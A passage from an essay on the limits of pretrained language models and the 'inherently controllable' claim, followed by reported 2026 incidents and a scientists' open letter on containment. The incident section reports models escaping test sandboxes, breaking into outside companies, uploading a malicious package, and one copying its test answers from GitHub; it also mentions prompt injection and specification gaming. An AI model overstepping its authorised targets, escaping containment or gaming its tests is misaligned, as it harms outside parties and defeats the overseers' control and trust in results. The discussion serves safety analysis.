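3. Instruction tuning, which is further training on requests and good answers, lets the model do them without examples. The researchers think it does this by giving the model another way into the same mechanism.
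4. In-context learning, memory and skill with language therefore account for the results, and there is no need to assume that an ability to reason has emerged.

Much depends on the third step. Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025), in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, tested it by instruction-tuning 90 models based on Llama 2 and Mistral, with 7 or 13 billion weights. They compared each tuned model with its base model, which was given examples in the prompt. Tuned and base models tended to do well and badly on the same tasks. The researchers conclude that the original training data limit both kinds of model. They also point to earlier findings that tuned models struggle when a familiar task follows unfamiliar rules, such as adding in base 9, where 7 plus 5 is written 13.

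The correlation is evidence that instruction tuning builds on what a model already has, but it can't establish a limit on how much tuning can add. Pupils' marks before and after a course are usually correlated, even when the course taught all of them a great deal. The correlation is also weak evidence about other kinds of training or much larger models.

The public claim went further than either paper's experiments. The University of Bath's press release, *AI poses no existential threat to humanity* (2024), called language models "inherently controllable, predictable and safe". It said that people could misuse the models, but that the models were highly unlikely to gain complex reasoning skills. TU Darmstadt's version, *LLMs* (2024), was more careful. Its headline was that independent, complex thinking was "not (yet)" possible, and Gurevych stressed that the results did not mean AI was no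 threat at all. She recommended studying other risks, such as fake news.

In *Large language models are not an existential threat to humanity*, Tayyar Madabushi (2025) connects the experiments to the claim. He argues that a model that works by following examples needs clear instructions for anything beyond the most obvious tasks, so it lacks the autonomy to become dangerous. The British government used his research in a discussion paper for its 2023 AI Safety Summit.

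This argument has at least two gaps. First, a model that does only what its instructions require is controllable, but the instructions may come from a criminal or, in prompt injection, from a stranger's web page. Second, the instructions may be clear but incomplete. Somebody who tells an agent to pass a test has usually not listed everything it must leave alone. Neither danger requires a skill that emerged without training. The statement about future reasoning skills was also a forecast, which tests on existing models could not settle.

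### The break-ins of 2026

Events since then have contradicted that forecast. In 2026, several companies disclosed that models had attacked outside systems or evaded their restrictions during tests. The table combines the accounts in InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026) and Karadeglija's *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made* (2026).

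| Developer | What the models did | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models | They got out of a restricted test environment |
| Anthropic | Claude models broke into three companies, and one uploaded a malicious software package that reached 15 systems | A testing partner's environment was connected to the internet by mistake |
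| Meta | Muse Spark broke into another company | A similar mistake in the test set-up |
| Google | Gemini broke into three companies | A test of the model's cybersecurity abilities |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 copied the answers to its test from GitHub | It got around the restrictions of its test environment |

The OpenAI models were working on ExploitGym, a test in which agents have to turn 898 real software flaws into working attacks. A defender of the 2024 study could therefore reply that people had asked for hacking, so the models showed only skills that someone had trained or requested. That is a reasonable reply about skill, but it doesn't support the claim that models are predictable, because no human had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Tayyar Madabushi had dismissed the fear that a model might do something "completely unexpected, innovative and potentially dangerous". This attack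 was completely unexpected and potentially dangerous, whether or not it was innovative. The study's narrower finding, about why the models it tested did well on certain tasks, may still be right.

According to Emarat Al Youm's *خبير ألماني يحذر من مخاطر متزايدة للذكاء الاصطناعي على الأمن السيبراني* (2026), Andreas Dengel, who heads DFKI's site in Kaiserslautern, said that the systems had not acted on purpose and that their aim had been to solve the task, not to escape. In his account, problems start when someone gives a system an imprecise goal or leaves out ethical limits, and the system finds a shortcut. Dengel was talking about cybersecurity, but his account is a standard description of specification gaming. The pinball network behaved in the same way, though it involved a pinball table rather than other people's computers.

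*Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) reported that the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun sees these incidents mainly as engineering failures. The Anthropic and Meta cases support his view, since a correctly configured test would have had no route to a real company. But his explanation is compatible with Dengel's, because either a better barrier or a model that kept to its authorised targets would alone have prevented these attacks.

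### The open letter

On 13 October 2026, scientists from 34 countries published *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026), which accepts both explanations. They write that the incidents can count as evidence that alignment is important or as an irresponsible lapse in ordinary security practice, and they want better work on both. The letter had 420 signatories in an early version and 499 by 19 October, according to InfoCom. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun.

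The signatories ask organisations that develop, use or test models capable of cyberattacks to contain them securely at once, starting by disconnecting them from the internet. They also want an international body to set standards for alignment and for forms of containment that allow more access. Organisations would have to report every containment failure to that body, which would eventually make the reports public.

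Signatories at German institutions include Rebekka Burkholz and Thorsten Eisenhofer of CISPA, Kevin Borgolte and Asja Fischer of Ruhr University Bochum, and Gilles Barthe of the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy. Daniel Arp, who led the study of ten pitfalls in security research and is now in Vienna, also signed, as did Plamen Angelov and Battista Biggio, two editors of the ELSA agenda. Fritz was not among the first 420 signatories, which may mean only that he hadn't seen the letter.

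In 2023, Angelov and Biggio helped write an agenda that left alignment to a larger debate. Three years later, they signed a letter that names misaligned goals as a possible cause of security failures. This is a real change in what security researchers will treat as their own problem. However, signing a letter takes little effort, and this one gives security engineers an immediate task with a known method, while alignment researchers get support for more research and a future standard.

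The known method, disconnecting the model, also has a narrow use. A laboratory can do this while it tests the model's hacking skills, but an assistant that reads web pages and answers e-mail has to be online. The signatories want the actions permitted to such systems to reflect our "currently limited ability to predict" what a model will do. They leave the proposed international body to work out how much access that allows.
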